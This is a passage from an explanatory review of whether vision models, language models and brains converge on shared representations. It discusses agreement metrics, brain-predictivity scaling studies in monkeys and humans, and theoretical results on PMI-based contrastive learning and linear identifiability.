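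Scores rose with caption length up to between 100 and 250 words, then stopped improving, even with descriptions of 1,000 words. Koepke and colleagues infer that the remaining gap comes from organisation rather than missing information. This is plausible, but length is an imperfect measure of information. Gemini's captions may omit the same visual features at any length, and averaging a language model's representation over 1,000 words may blur the details the captions do include.

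The original Wikipedia captions are a clearer problem. Similarity between language models from different families was only 0.75 on these captions, compared with 0.92 or more on Gemini's descriptions. So the captions account for part of the low similarity in studies that used them.

The same-modality ceiling may also be too high a standard. Herbst and colleagues compared models on captions from DOCCI and from COCO, a set of everyday photographs. Mutual kNN scores were about 0.5 between models of the same modality and a little over 0.3 between the best separately trained vision and language models. The vision and text halves of CLIP scored lower than those separately trained pairs, although CLIP is very good at matching pictures with captions. A model can therefore match pictures and text accurately even if its two halves give the same item different neighbours.

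### Which pictures models agree about

All the scores so far average over many items, which hides whether models agree a little about everything or a lot about some pictures. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, measured agreement one picture at a time. They took four large vision models with different training, gave each the same 1,024 Wikipedia pictures, and rotated the four representations until they lay as close as possible to a common average. For picture j and model i, the remaining gap is

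rᵢⱼ = ‖(NᵢTᵢ)ⱼ − Jⱼ‖

where Nᵢ is the model's table of numbers, Tᵢ is its rotation, and J is the common average. A picture with small gaps in all four models is one that they represent alike.

Vision models were up to twice as similar to language models on the pictures with the smallest gaps as on randomly chosen pictures or those with the largest gaps. Removing the quarter of pictures with the largest gaps raised the similarity for every pair of vision and language models, and removing the quarter with the smallest gaps lowered it. When Hosseini and colleagues built the common average from three of the vision models, the gaps also predicted which pictures the fourth would place unusually, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.43. These correlations are modest, so each model still has many disagreements of its own.

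Two of the four vision models learned from captions, which probably favours pictures that are easy to describe. This would make the higher similarity to language models less surprising, although DINOv2, which learned without captions, was among the models with the largest effect. Hosseini and colleagues haven't yet identified what the pictures the models agree on have in common. If each shows a single, familiar object, that would support the idea that some boundaries are easier to find than others.

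Researchers could ask the same question across larger groups of models. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations (2026)* fits a transformation from each model into one shared space, then scores each new item by how similar its representations are there, averaged over every pair of models. Ranking items by this score would be more useful for studying boundaries than a single average over all items, because it would show which kinds of things the models agree on.

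### Different orders within shared categories

Koepke and colleagues compare vision and language models to animals with different Umwelten, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a particular organism perceives it. A tick, for example, perceives differences in warmth, while a bat perceives echoes. On this view, the two kinds of model overlap in their broad categories but arrange what is inside those categories differently.

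Learners with different kinds of input seem to separate cats from lorries and to agree roughly on how such categories relate, which supports part of the natural abstraction hypothesis. The evidence that they agree on finer boundaries is much weaker, but this doesn't show that those boundaries exist only for one kind of learner. Pose and make are both real properties of a car, and a vision model that groups cars by pose may still encode make in a less prominent direction. Similarity scores mostly reflect which properties most affect the distances between representations, and are weak evidence of which properties a model could recover if a task required them.

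The properties a system represents most prominently matter a great deal, though, when someone teaches it a concept by example. Suppose someone shows two systems five side-view photographs of the same hatchback and asks for more of the same. A system that arranges cars by pose would return other cars seen from the side, and one that arranges them by make would return the same hatchback from any angle. Both systems have the category "car", and both answers fit the examples. A person who wanted the hatchback would need to add a photograph of it from another angle.

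## Whether larger models become more like brains

The comparisons so far were between models, which could agree with each other without agreeing with people. Huh and colleagues claimed that networks also come to resemble brains, because both have to extract the structure in images, text and sound efficiently. If so, more capable models should predict recordings of brain activity better. Early studies found that they did, but later ones found that the improvement levels off, and one research group reports that predictions then get worse.

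### How researchers score a model against a brain

Researchers give a model the same pictures or stories they give an animal or a person. They usually measure brain activity with implanted electrodes in monkeys and with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) in people. fMRI measures blood oxygen in voxels, cubes of tissue a few millimetres wide that each contain a very large number of neurons.

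This produces two tables with a row for each picture. X holds the numbers from one layer of the model, and Y has a column for each electrode or voxel. The researcher looks for a linear map W that turns the model's numbers into predicted responses, by minimising

‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the prediction error, and the second penalises large weights, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. The researcher then uses W to predict the responses to pictures that were not used in the fitting. The correlation between predicted and actual responses is the model's brain predictivity. For example, Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, used recordings from 168 sites in the inferotemporal (IT) cortex of macaques, a late stage of the visual pathway that is important for recognising objects. They fitted the map on 90% of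 2,560 pictures, tested it on the other 10%, and repeated this ten times.

Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1, because neurons respond a little differently each time an animal sees the same picture. A raw score therefore confounds the quality of the model with the reliability of the recording, as *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) points out. Researchers correct for this by dividing the score by a noise ceiling, an estimate of what a perfect model would score. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, recorded people listening to podcasts and used the formula

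r_max = 1 / √(1 + (noise / signal) / N)

Here N is the number of times a person heard the test story, "signal" is the variance that a perfect model could predict, and "noise" is the remaining variance. If the noise is ten times the signal, the ceiling is 0.30 for one hearing and 0.71 for the average of ten. A model whose predictions correlate at 0.35 with that average would reach about half the ceiling.

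Researchers usually fit a map for every layer and keep the best one, which favours deeper models for the reason given earlier. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) even uses the best layer for each voxel separately. Gokce and Schrimpf reduced this bias by choosing the layer for each brain area once and reusing it for versions of the same model trained on less data. Their scores also agreed almost perfectly with scores on private recordings.

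### Why a high score can be weak evidence

Testing on held-out pictures prevents a map from scoring well by memorising responses, but the map can still hide large differences between a model and a brain. Suppose a patch of cortex responds to a car's make but not its pose. Even if a model arranges cars by pose, as in the previous section's example, the map can amplify any trace of make in the model's representation and discard the rest. With enough data, this model could score about as well as one that arranges cars by make.

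Features that the brain lacks barely lower a model's score, since the map from model to brain can give them weights close to zero. A larger model with a wider layer has more features that the map can use, so its score may rise even if its representation as a whole is no more like the brain's.

*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) shows that the measured similarity between models and brains depends heavily on the map used to compare them. The study fitted maps from four networks to fMRI data and tested how often a picture's mapped representation was closest to the brain's representation of the same picture, out of 515 pictures. A map restricted to something close to a rotation identified the right picture at most 29% of the time, while ridge regression, the flexible method described above, did so up to 51% of the time. Matching one person's brain to another's was right 82%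 of the time, although this used a shared space instead of either kind of map.

Flexible maps also make it hard to tell models apart. According to *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026), models with very different architectures and training now match neural data about equally well, especially when the map is flexible. The thesis *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) reports that, for 141 neurons in a brain area that responds to motion, ridge regression barely distinguished between the models, while another measure of similarity separated them much more clearly. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) adds that linear maps, RSA and CKA are insensitive to what individual neurons respond to.

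A network's score can even change a lot while its outputs stay the same. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes a method for adjusting a network's weights without changing what the network does. Using it to raise or lower a network's predictivity for IT changed the score by as much as switching to a different architecture. The method searched for weights that changed predictivity, so ordinary training runs probably differ less. But if two networks that behave identically can score so differently, a model's small lead is weak evidence that it is the better account of the brain.

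Untrained networks also score above zero. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, found that an untrained DINOv3 vision model had an average correlation of 0.03 with fMRI responses to pictures, about a third of the 0.09 it reached after training. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture, start especially high. Even with random weights, these filters respond to local contrast and preserve its location, as early visual areas do.

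### A plateau in the visual cortex of monkeys

Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions to test whether scale makes them more like brains. Most earlier studies had compared ready-made models that differed in architecture, data and training method at once. Gokce and Schrimpf varied the size of the networks and trained them on between one and 300 pictures per category, or on the full dataset. They measured how well each network predicted neural responses in four areas of the macaque visual pathway (V1, V2, V4 and IT), and averaged the results as a fraction of the maximum possible score.

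They also compared the networks' behaviour with that of primates, using which objects each confused with which others in 240 pictures. They fitted two curves:

neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, divided by 10¹³. As C grows, the neural score approaches 0.48 and the behavioural score approaches 1. The table gives the values of the two curves at several amounts of compute.

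| Training operations | Neural score | Behavioural score |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10²¹ | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.48 | 0.77 |

The behavioural score keeps rising, but very slowly. Its gap from a perfect score is 1.4 C^(−0.06), so each halving of the gap takes 2^(1/0.06), or about 100,000, times as much compute. This factor is sensitive to rounding in the exponent, and would be about 43,000 with an exponent of 0.065 and about 300,000 with 0.055. The neural score halves its gap from its limit of 0.48 with only about 76 times the compute, but it has little left to gain.

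Gokce and Schrimpf warn that their curves may not hold outside the range they tested. The prediction of perfect behavioural similarity is especially uncertain, because it is hard to tell where such a slowly rising curve will level off. Behavioural similarity was also closely correlated with accuracy at recognising objects, so it may have risen partly because better networks make fewer mistakes that primates would not make.

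Neural and behavioral similarity both benefited more from additional data than from larger networks. Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that the best use of ten times as much compute is about five times the data and twice the parameters. Scaling improved similarity to IT more than to V1 and V2. Neural similarity also plateaued in networks trained without labels, and different architectures reached similar levels.

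The kind of data mattered too. Networks trained on photographs of places fell below the curve for those trained on general collections of objects, and training on handwritten digits hardly helped. So learning a visual task well isn't enough to make a network brain-like, which fits Huh and colleagues' view that a system has to be able to do a wide range of tasks.

The plateau of 0.48 is relative to a noise ceiling, which estimates how well a perfect model could predict the recorded responses. Another monkey's brain might not reach that ceiling either, so the score does not mean that the networks are 48% of the way to matching a monkey's visual system. The plateau could come from real differences between networks and brains, from the limits of a linear map, or from what these particular architectures and datasets have in common.

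### Why one group found a decline

Drew Linsley, Thomas Serre and colleagues reported a less favourable trend for IT in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023). They tested how well 135 networks predicted recordings from neurons in two monkeys. The neurons were in patches of IT that respond strongly to faces but also to other objects. Each monkey saw only 14 pictures, but the researchers moved each picture around to record the response to every part of it. Among the networks that best predicted these responses at each level of ImageNet accuracy, the more accurate ones predicted them less well.

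Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that predictivity for inferior temporal cortex (IT) rose with ImageNet accuracy up to about 70%, then fell. These results came from Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks models by how well they match brains. At the peak, the best network explained about half of the neural variance. They also tested hundreds of networks from a standard library, of which 111 were as accurate as people at recognising objects and four were more accurate. One of the four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched IT no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

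One study might find a plateau and the other a decline for several reasons. Linsley and colleagues followed the best-case frontier, the highest neural score any network achieves at each level of accuracy. Suppose 50 networks with 70% accuracy have neural scores between 0.40 and 0.50, and four networks with 90% accuracy have neural scores between 0.42 and 0.45. The frontier falls from 0.50 to 0.45, while the average might hardly change.

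A few unusual networks can therefore determine where the frontier starts to fall. On Brain-Score, that point was set by VOneGRCNN-52e-full, a recurrent network whose first stage imitates the primary visual cortex. The frontier might fall after it partly because few people have built similar networks with higher accuracy.

Gokce and Schrimpf, by contrast, fitted curves to all their networks with a formula that can level off but cannot turn downwards, so a mild decline would have looked like a plateau. They averaged scores over four brain areas, while the decline is in IT alone, and plotted them against compute instead of accuracy. They also trained their networks on a fairly small range of image collections, whereas many of the networks in the 2025 study were trained first on much larger collections of web images and then on ImageNet labels. The later training on labels may matter too, as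 a study of human visual cortex discussed below suggests.

The plateau is better supported than the decline because it was found in a controlled experiment, but both are evidence against the idea that vision models keep becoming more like visual cortex as they improve.

Linsley and colleagues attribute the decline to the features that accurate networks use. They asked people to mark the parts of a picture that matter for recognising the object, and compared these maps with the parts that most influenced a network's decision. Beyond a certain accuracy, the two diverged, and networks relied more on backgrounds, textures and even watermarks. A watermark can help predict a photograph's ImageNet label, but it isn't part of the object. Accuracy on such a test may therefore be the wrong measure of how well a network has found the boundaries of things.

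To test this explanation, the 2023 study trained six networks to recognise objects and to base their decisions on the parts that people had marked. This made all the recorded areas in both monkeys significantly easier to predict than with the best ordinary network. This suggests that the limit on the ordinary networks came largely from their training rather than from noise in the recordings. The improvement needed data from people, so it is not an example of networks finding brain-like features on their own.

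### Size, training and images in human vision

Studies have found that larger models predict activity in the human visual cortex slightly better. Matsuyama, Sasaki and Nishimoto (2023), in *Applicability of scaling laws to vision encoding models*, found that fMRI predictions improved with size among vision models of 86 million to 4.3 billion parameters. But those models differed in more than size. Raugel and colleagues trained versions of DINOv3 from scratch to vary model size, amount of training and type of image separately.

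The average correlation with fMRI responses was 0.096 for a model with 21 million parameters, 0.101 for 86 million, 0.105 for 300 million and 0.107 for 1.1 billion. Each roughly fourfold increase in size raised the correlation by less, first by 0.005, then 0.004, then 0.002. These results fit the plateau in monkeys better than steady convergence. The largest DINOv3, with 7 billion parameters, reached only 0.09 in a separate analysis, though the two analyses may not be directly comparable. Size helped more in higher areas, including parts of the prefrontal cortex, than in early visual areas.

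Training made a much bigger difference than size. The model reached half of its final score after about 2% of its training, and it matched early visual areas sooner than prefrontal ones. The further an area was from V1, the longer the model took to match it, with a correlation of 0.91. Raugel and colleagues compare this order to childhood development, since the areas the model matched last also expand most as people grow up.

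They also trained three identical models on 10 million images each, one on ordinary photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells. All three became more similar to the brain during training, even though human vision did not develop from looking at microscope images. This is some of the better evidence that learners can find the same features in different data, at least simple ones such as edges and textures. The model trained on ordinary photographs still did better in nearly every region, including V1. Those photographs came from sources such as Instagram, so its advantage could come from the world people live in, their choices of what to photograph, or both.

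Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Scale-Invariance Drives Convergence in AI and Brain Representations*, looked for a property of representations that explains why some models match the brain better than others. "Scale" in the title refers to the size of a neighbourhood of similar representations, not the size of a model. For each picture, they estimated how many dimensions its nearest neighbours spread out in, and checked whether that number stayed about the same as they included more neighbours. They also tested whether small neighbourhoods were arranged like larger ones.

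Among 60 vision models, those that were more stable in both ways predicted fMRI responses better. In a visual area that responds to bodies, the models explained 16% to 25% of the variance. Models trained on larger datasets, or on language as well as pictures, were more stable. Further training on labels reduced the similarity across neighbourhood sizes, and models without this further training matched the brain better if they had also learned from language. The networks in the 2025 study by Linsley and colleagues were all trained on ImageNet labels, so label training could explain part of their decline.

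The results don't show that scale-invariance drives convergence, as the paper's title claims, because the models also differed in data, architecture and training method. Any of these differences could make a model both more scale-invariant and more similar to the brain. To test the claim, researchers would have to change scale-invariance in otherwise identical models.

### Language models and fMRI

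Antonello and colleagues found in 2023 that larger language models predicted people's brain activity better. Three people each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories in a scanner, and the researchers predicted their responses using OPT models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Predictions improved by about 4.4% for every tenfold increase in parameters, and by about 32% for the speech models in OpenAI's Whisper family. Using ten times as many stories for fitting improved predictions by 122%, so the amount of brain data mattered far more than the size of the model.

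Predictions of brain activity from the OPT models stopped improving at about 30 billion parameters, but this plateau may have come from the regression rather than from the models' representations. Blood oxygen responds several seconds after a person hears a word, so the regression used four copies of the model's numbers with different delays. A layer of OPT-30B has 7,168 numbers per word, which makes 28,672 inputs. A layer of OPT-66B has 9,216, which makes 36,864. There were about 33,000 data points for each voxel, so the larger model gave the regression more inputs than data points, and predictions got worse.

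Parameter count is also only a rough measure of a language model's capability. *fMRI predictors based on language models of increasing complexity* (2024) found that scores rose with size within families such as GPT-2 and Qwen1.5, but older families did worse than newer ones. For instance, OPT-13B is weaker on language tasks than Mistral-7B, which has about half as many parameters.

Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, found an earlier plateau in three newer families of language models. In recordings of nine people listening to stories, models with 3 billion parameters predicted brain activity about as well as models with 7 to 14 billion. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 3-billion and 14-billion models differed by 0.000 on average, and both beat the 1.5-billion model by 0.07.

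Most methods of compressing the models, which stored weights with less precision or removed the smallest ones, hardly changed the brain scores. The compressed models nevertheless did worse on tests of syntax, word forms and the links between sentences. If a model can lose some of its language ability without getting worse at predicting brain activity, brain predictivity is not a good measure of how much of human language processing the model shares.

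However, the experiment was not well suited to detecting the benefits of larger models. Oota and colleagues had 3,737 time points for fitting and, like Antonello and colleagues, used four delays. The map therefore has more inputs than data points for any layer wider than about 930 numbers, and every model they tested has wider layers than that. They also let each model see only the 20 words before the current one, which leaves out much of the context a larger model could use to follow a story. A plateau at 3 billion parameters probably depends partly on these choices.

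A more basic objection is that brain scores may reflect features much simpler than language. Brain activity changes slowly, so recordings made a few seconds apart resemble each other. If researchers choose test moments at random, many will be next to moments used for fitting, and even a feature that only tracks the passage of time could predict them. Testing on whole stories that were not used for fitting, as Antonello and colleagues did, avoids this problem. But features such as word length or sentence position may still predict responses, and a language model's representation contains them too.

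Wider layers are another possible source of high scores. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 fMRI studies. In one of them, Lin and colleagues compared trained language models with untrained ones of the same architecture and width. After they accounted for what the untrained models could predict, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Some of the early gains from model scale were therefore probably due to width. This correction could also remove real similarity, though, if trained and untrained models can predict the same responses.

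López-Cardona and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the studies support the Platonic hypothesis. Other results in their review show that simple features don't explain everything. Gabriele Merlin and Mariya Toneva found that language models still predicted activity in the brain's language areas after the researchers controlled for word-level information and for how well the models predict the next word. But Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, already matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions. This supports the idea that learning from language makes a model more like the brain, but not that the similarity keeps growing with more data.

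The review's overall conclusion is harder to accept because 22 of its 25 studies used fitted maps to predict brain activity and so share the weaknesses of that method. Even if the similarity is real, its cause is disputed. *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* (2026) suggests that the human language system and large language models may have converged on a similar computational strategy. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) describes a rival view, that the similarity is a side effect of brains and models learning general representations from similar natural input.

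### Whether the features that models share are the ones brains use

If brains and models converge because of the world, the features that most models share should match the brain best. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, tested this on hundreds of thousands of dimensions from vision networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. Dimensions that appeared in many networks were the most similar to people's fMRI responses. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions barely changed its representational similarity to the brain.

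A short post on the forum LessWrong called this among the strongest evidence yet for the natural abstraction hypothesis. The result helps rule out the possibility that each network resembles the brain in its own way. But it also suggests that the similarity is mostly coarse, since fewer than ten dimensions are unlikely to capture the difference between Siamese and Burmese cats. This fits the coarse agreement between vision and language models described in the previous section. However, fMRI may miss finer similarities because each voxel averages over so many neurons.

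*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) found a similar pattern with recordings from IT in macaques. Across 162 vision models, those whose dimensions were more widely shared better predicted both the recordings (correlation 0.74) and people's judgements of which objects are similar (0.76). However, when nine models were trained further on such judgements, eight became more similar to other models. A dimension may therefore be widely shared partly because many models have learned from people, not only because it is a feature of the world.

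In an earlier paper, *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, Hosseini and colleagues chose sentences and pictures that several models represented alike, and others that the models represented differently. Models matched brain responses better on the stimuli they represented alike. This result would be expected if brains and models share a common representation, but some stimuli may also be easier for any system to represent.

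*Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* gives a reason to doubt that the common representation explains much. It used the same score to measure how similarly different models represent each picture and how similarly different people's visual cortex does. The pictures that people's brains represented alike were mostly not the ones that models such as ResNets represented alike. This was true even in higher visual areas, whose work is most like the models' task of recognising objects. If a single cause produced both kinds of agreement, they should have overlapped more.

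## Arguments that the structure of the world drives convergence

Vision models, language models and brains share some structure, but experiments so far don't show why. According to the Platonic hypothesis, they share it because they all learn about the same world. Huh and colleagues support this with an argument about how training works and a proof for an idealised world, and other researchers have proved related theorems about when learners must end up alike. All of these results hold only under certain conditions, so their value as evidence depends on how closely real models and data meet those conditions.

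### Three pressures on training

Engineers train a model by searching a large set of functions for one that makes few errors on the training data, usually with some preference for simple functions. Huh and colleagues argue that as models scale up, each part of this process pushes them towards the same representation.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" calls one pressure toward convergence the multitask scaling hypothesis. Each training example and each task rules out some representations, so fewer representations can handle many tasks than can handle a few. A network that only has to tell cats from lorries could rely on fur, but fur alone would not be enough if it also had to predict how cats move.

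This is true, since anything that can do every task on a long list can also do any part of the list. But the remaining representations may still differ from each other. The gear learner that stores ωT and ω/T can work out anything that the learner with ω and T can, so no list of tasks rules out one and keeps the other. Tasks separate them only if the rest of the network is limited, for example to a linear map, which cannot recover T from ωT and ω/T.

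To converge, the learners also need similar tasks. In the 36-pixel game from the opening section, more tasks about the top and bottom halves would narrow system A's options, and more tasks about the rim would narrow system B's, without bringing the two closer together. Large models trained on much of the internet probably face similar tasks, but that similarity reflects their training data as well as the world.

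The capacity hypothesis is that a larger model is more likely to be able to represent the best solution. Two small models may learn different approximations to it, while two large ones both reach it. Huh and colleagues introduce this argument with "Suppose there is a globally optimal representation", but they don't argue for this premise, and the whole case depends on it.

Training rewards a network for its outputs, and many representations can lead to the same outputs. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and the best output is six times the input. The weights 2 and 3 are optimal, but so are 1 and 6, or 0.5 and 12. Adding neurons to a layer creates more ways to change the weights without changing the output. Greater capacity therefore helps models reach the best outputs but doesn't by itself make their representations alike.

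Huh and colleagues recognise this gap and fill it with the simplicity bias hypothesis, that networks tend towards simple solutions and that larger networks do so more strongly. This works if a single solution is simplest for all learners. The Pacific navigators and their modern counterparts both used fairly simple methods, but different ones. Architecture also affects what counts as simple, because a pattern that repeats across a picture is simpler for a convolutional network than for a network that has to learn each location separately.

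A preference for simplicity is also a property of the learner. If two networks are alike because engineers penalised large weights in both, their similarity is evidence about the penalty rather than the world. Huh and colleagues connect simplicity to the world by assuming that the fundamental laws of nature are simple. Even if they are, it doesn't follow that the boundary around a cat or a firm is simple.

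### From events in the world to inner products

The proof avoids these difficulties by describing a world simple enough to calculate what the best representation is. It has six steps:

1. The world is a sequence of separate events, drawn from an unknown probability distribution.
2. A sensor turns each event into an observation, such as a picture, a sound or a word. The same event always produces the same observation, and different events produce different ones.
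3. Some observations tend to occur close together in time. Write P(a, b) for the probability that a pair of nearby observations consists of a and b, and P(a) for how often a occurs.
4. A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations. Some are real pairs that occurred close together, and others are random pairs. It gives each observation x a list of numbers f(x) and uses the inner product of two lists to judge whether the pair is real.
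5. The best possible learner sets the inner product equal to the log odds that the pair is real:

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c

6. A one-to-one sensor leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the right-hand side has the same value for two pictures as for the two words that describe the same events. Learners with different sensors therefore arrive at the same inner products, up to the constant c.

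The logarithm in step 5 is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b. It is positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance, zero if equally often, and negative if less often. For this kind of learner, c is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of real pairs in training.

For example, a world might contain four events: a cat, a dog, a lorry and a bus. Each occurs a quarter of the time, and 32 nearby pairs are distributed as follows.

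| | Cat | Dog | Lorry | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Lorry | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Bus | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Random pairing would put 2 in every cell. With logarithms to base 2, the PMI is log₂(4/2) = 1 for an event with itself, log₂(2/2) = 0 for a cat with a dog, and log₂(1/2) = −1 for a cat with a lorry. If the learner gets two real pairs for every random one, c is log₂ 2 = 1, and the best inner products are 2, 1 and 0. These lists produce them:

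- cat: (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- dog: (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0)
- lorry: (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0)
- bus: (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1)

The cat and the dog share an entry, and neither shares one with a vehicle. The squared distance is 2 between the cat and the dog and 4 between the cat and the lorry. A learner with a camera and a learner with a microphone could arrive at different lists, but their inner products and distances would match, so linear CKA and RSA between them would both be 1.

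Sometimes no lists have the required inner products. If the learner gets equal numbers of real and random pairs, c is 0 and the sixteen inner products in the example add up to −4. But that total must equal the squared length of the four lists' sum, which can't be negative, so the learner can only approximate the target. Huh and colleagues prove that some value of c allows exact lists if the world is smooth enough. Their condition would require each event in the example to occur near itself at least 8 times as often as chance predicts. Each does so only twice as often, yet exact lists exist for a suitable c, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Huh and colleagues expect they could relax it.

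### What happens when a sensor confuses two events

Real sensors are rarely one-to-one. Suppose the microphone records the same rumble for the lorry and the bus. Then 12 of the 32 pairs consist of two rumbles (4 + 2 + 2 + 4), compared with 8 expected by chance, so the PMI is log₂(12/8) = 0.58.

Now suppose another learner has a colour meter, and the cat and the lorry are white, the dog is brown and the bus is red. White occurs near white in 10 pairs, where 8 are again expected by chance, so the PMI is 0.32. White occurs near brown in 3 pairs, where 4 are expected by chance, so the PMI is −0.42. The table gives the squared distances for all three learners.

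| Pair | Camera (one-to-one) | Microphone | Colour meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 2 | 2 | 2.15 |
| Lorry and bus | 2 | 0 | 2.15 |
| Cat and lorry | 4 | 3.58 | 0 |
| Dog and lorry | 4 | 3.58 | 2.15 |
| Cat and bus | 4 | 3.58 | 2.15 |
| Dog and bus | 4 | 3.58 | 4 |

The microphone learner can't tell the vehicles apart, but it still separates them from the animals. Each event has the same nearest neighbour for the microphone learner as for the camera learner, so the two learners' mutual kNN with k = 1 is 1.0. The colour learner doesn't separate animals from vehicles. It represents the cat and the lorry identically, so the dog is equally close to both. Its mutual kNN with the camera learner is 0.25 on average if ties are broken at random, below the chance level of 0.33.

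Both faulty sensors carry 1.5 of the 2 bits of information about the events. So the cap on similarity that Huh and colleagues suggested, set by the information two inputs share, can be very loose. Learners with the same cap can agree almost completely or hardly at all. Their agreement depends on which events a sensor confuses. If it confuses events that play similar roles in the world, it preserves broad categories but loses fine ones. Vision and language models agree in roughly this way, though there may be other explanations.

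The proof also requires both learners to encounter events with the same frequencies. Suppose writers mention a dog near a cat as often as they mention a cat near a cat, so that the top left corner of the first table contains four 3s. The PMI of cat with dog then equals the PMI of cat with cat, and the distance between cat and dog is zero. A learner trained on this text couldn't distinguish the two animals, even though each has its own word. People write about things in different proportions than a camera would record, so this condition probably fails often.

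The proof also covers only certain contrastive learners, whereas the language models in Huh and colleagues' experiments predict the next token, and some of the vision models fill in missing parts of pictures. Shi and colleagues showed in the simple model described earlier that even contrastive learners can end up with different distances if their objectives differ. Huh and colleagues call their analysis a starting point for a fuller theory.

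"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" tests the PMI rule on real data, using colours. It counts how often pixel colours occur within four pixels of each other in small photographs, calculates the PMI, and turns it into a three-dimensional map of colours. It makes similar maps from two language models' representations of 20 colour words. Both kinds resemble CIELAB, a colour space designed so that equal distances correspond to equal differences in perceived colour.

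This is good evidence that co-occurrence can produce the same arrangement from pictures and from text. But colour is an easy case, because neighbouring pixels often belong to the same surface, so similar colours occur together. Cameras also record red, green and blue because these suit human eyes, which makes a match with human perception less surprising. There is no comparable test for categories like "firm".

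### When equal predictions force equal representations

For models that predict the next token, the relevant results concern identifiability, which is whether a model's behaviour determines what is inside it. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied models of the form

P(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

Here x is the input, such as the text so far, and y is a possible output, such as the next token. The model represents the input by a list f(x) in its last layer and each output by a list g(y). The sum runs over all possible outputs. GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT and many image classifiers have this form.

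Roeder and colleagues proved that if two such models give the same probabilities for every input, then their representations are the same up to an invertible linear map. To see why, suppose that each model represents a sentence by a single number and has to choose between "purred" and "barked". The log odds are

log [P(purred | x) / P(barked | x)] = (g(purred) − g(barked)) × f(x)

If the difference in brackets is 2 in one model and 1 in the other, the odds can only match if the second model's number for each sentence is twice the first model's. With M numbers per sentence, the same argument requires M pairs of outputs whose difference vectors are independent, and so at least M + 1 outputs. GPT-2 easily has enough, with about 50,000 tokens.

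The result is impressive because it doesn't depend on architecture or on the earlier layers. But a linear map can change which items are neighbours, so two models with identical predictions could still have a low mutual kNN score. The theorem also applies only to last layers of the same width in models with the same set of possible outputs, so it can't be used directly to compare a vision model with a language model.

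### Why nearly equal predictions are not enough

Separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions, and researchers usually measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average penalty for using one model's probabilities when outcomes follow the other's. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small while their representations remain far from linearly related.

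Their construction uses two models whose representations form one cluster per label. The clusters are in a different order in each model, so a category's neighbours in one are not its neighbours in the other. Nielsen and colleagues then increased the length of the vectors g(y) from 3 to 18, which made both models more confident. The KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average canonical correlation between the representations stayed at about 0.001, where 1 would mean a perfect linear match.

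KL divergence overlooks the difference because it gives very little weight to unlikely answers. Suppose two models see a photograph of a cat:

| | Cat | Dog | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9989 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Model 2 | 0.9989 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

The KL divergence is about 0.002. If both small probabilities were ten times smaller, it would be about 0.0002, although the models would differ just as much on whether a cat is more like a dog or a lorry. The probabilities of mistakes that the models rarely make contain the information about how categories are arranged.

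Training a language model minimises essentially this kind of penalty, so a very good score does not guarantee a particular arrangement of categories. Nielsen and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In one network the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses, although the two networks had almost the same test loss. But these networks had to fit all ten classes into two dimensions, which leaves little room for each class to be near everything it resembles. The KL divergence between the two networks was also 1.1, so their predictions weren't nearly identical.

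In a different toy task, networks with wider hidden layers were more alike on average and varied less between training runs. This fits the capacity hypothesis, though nobody has proved that it must happen.

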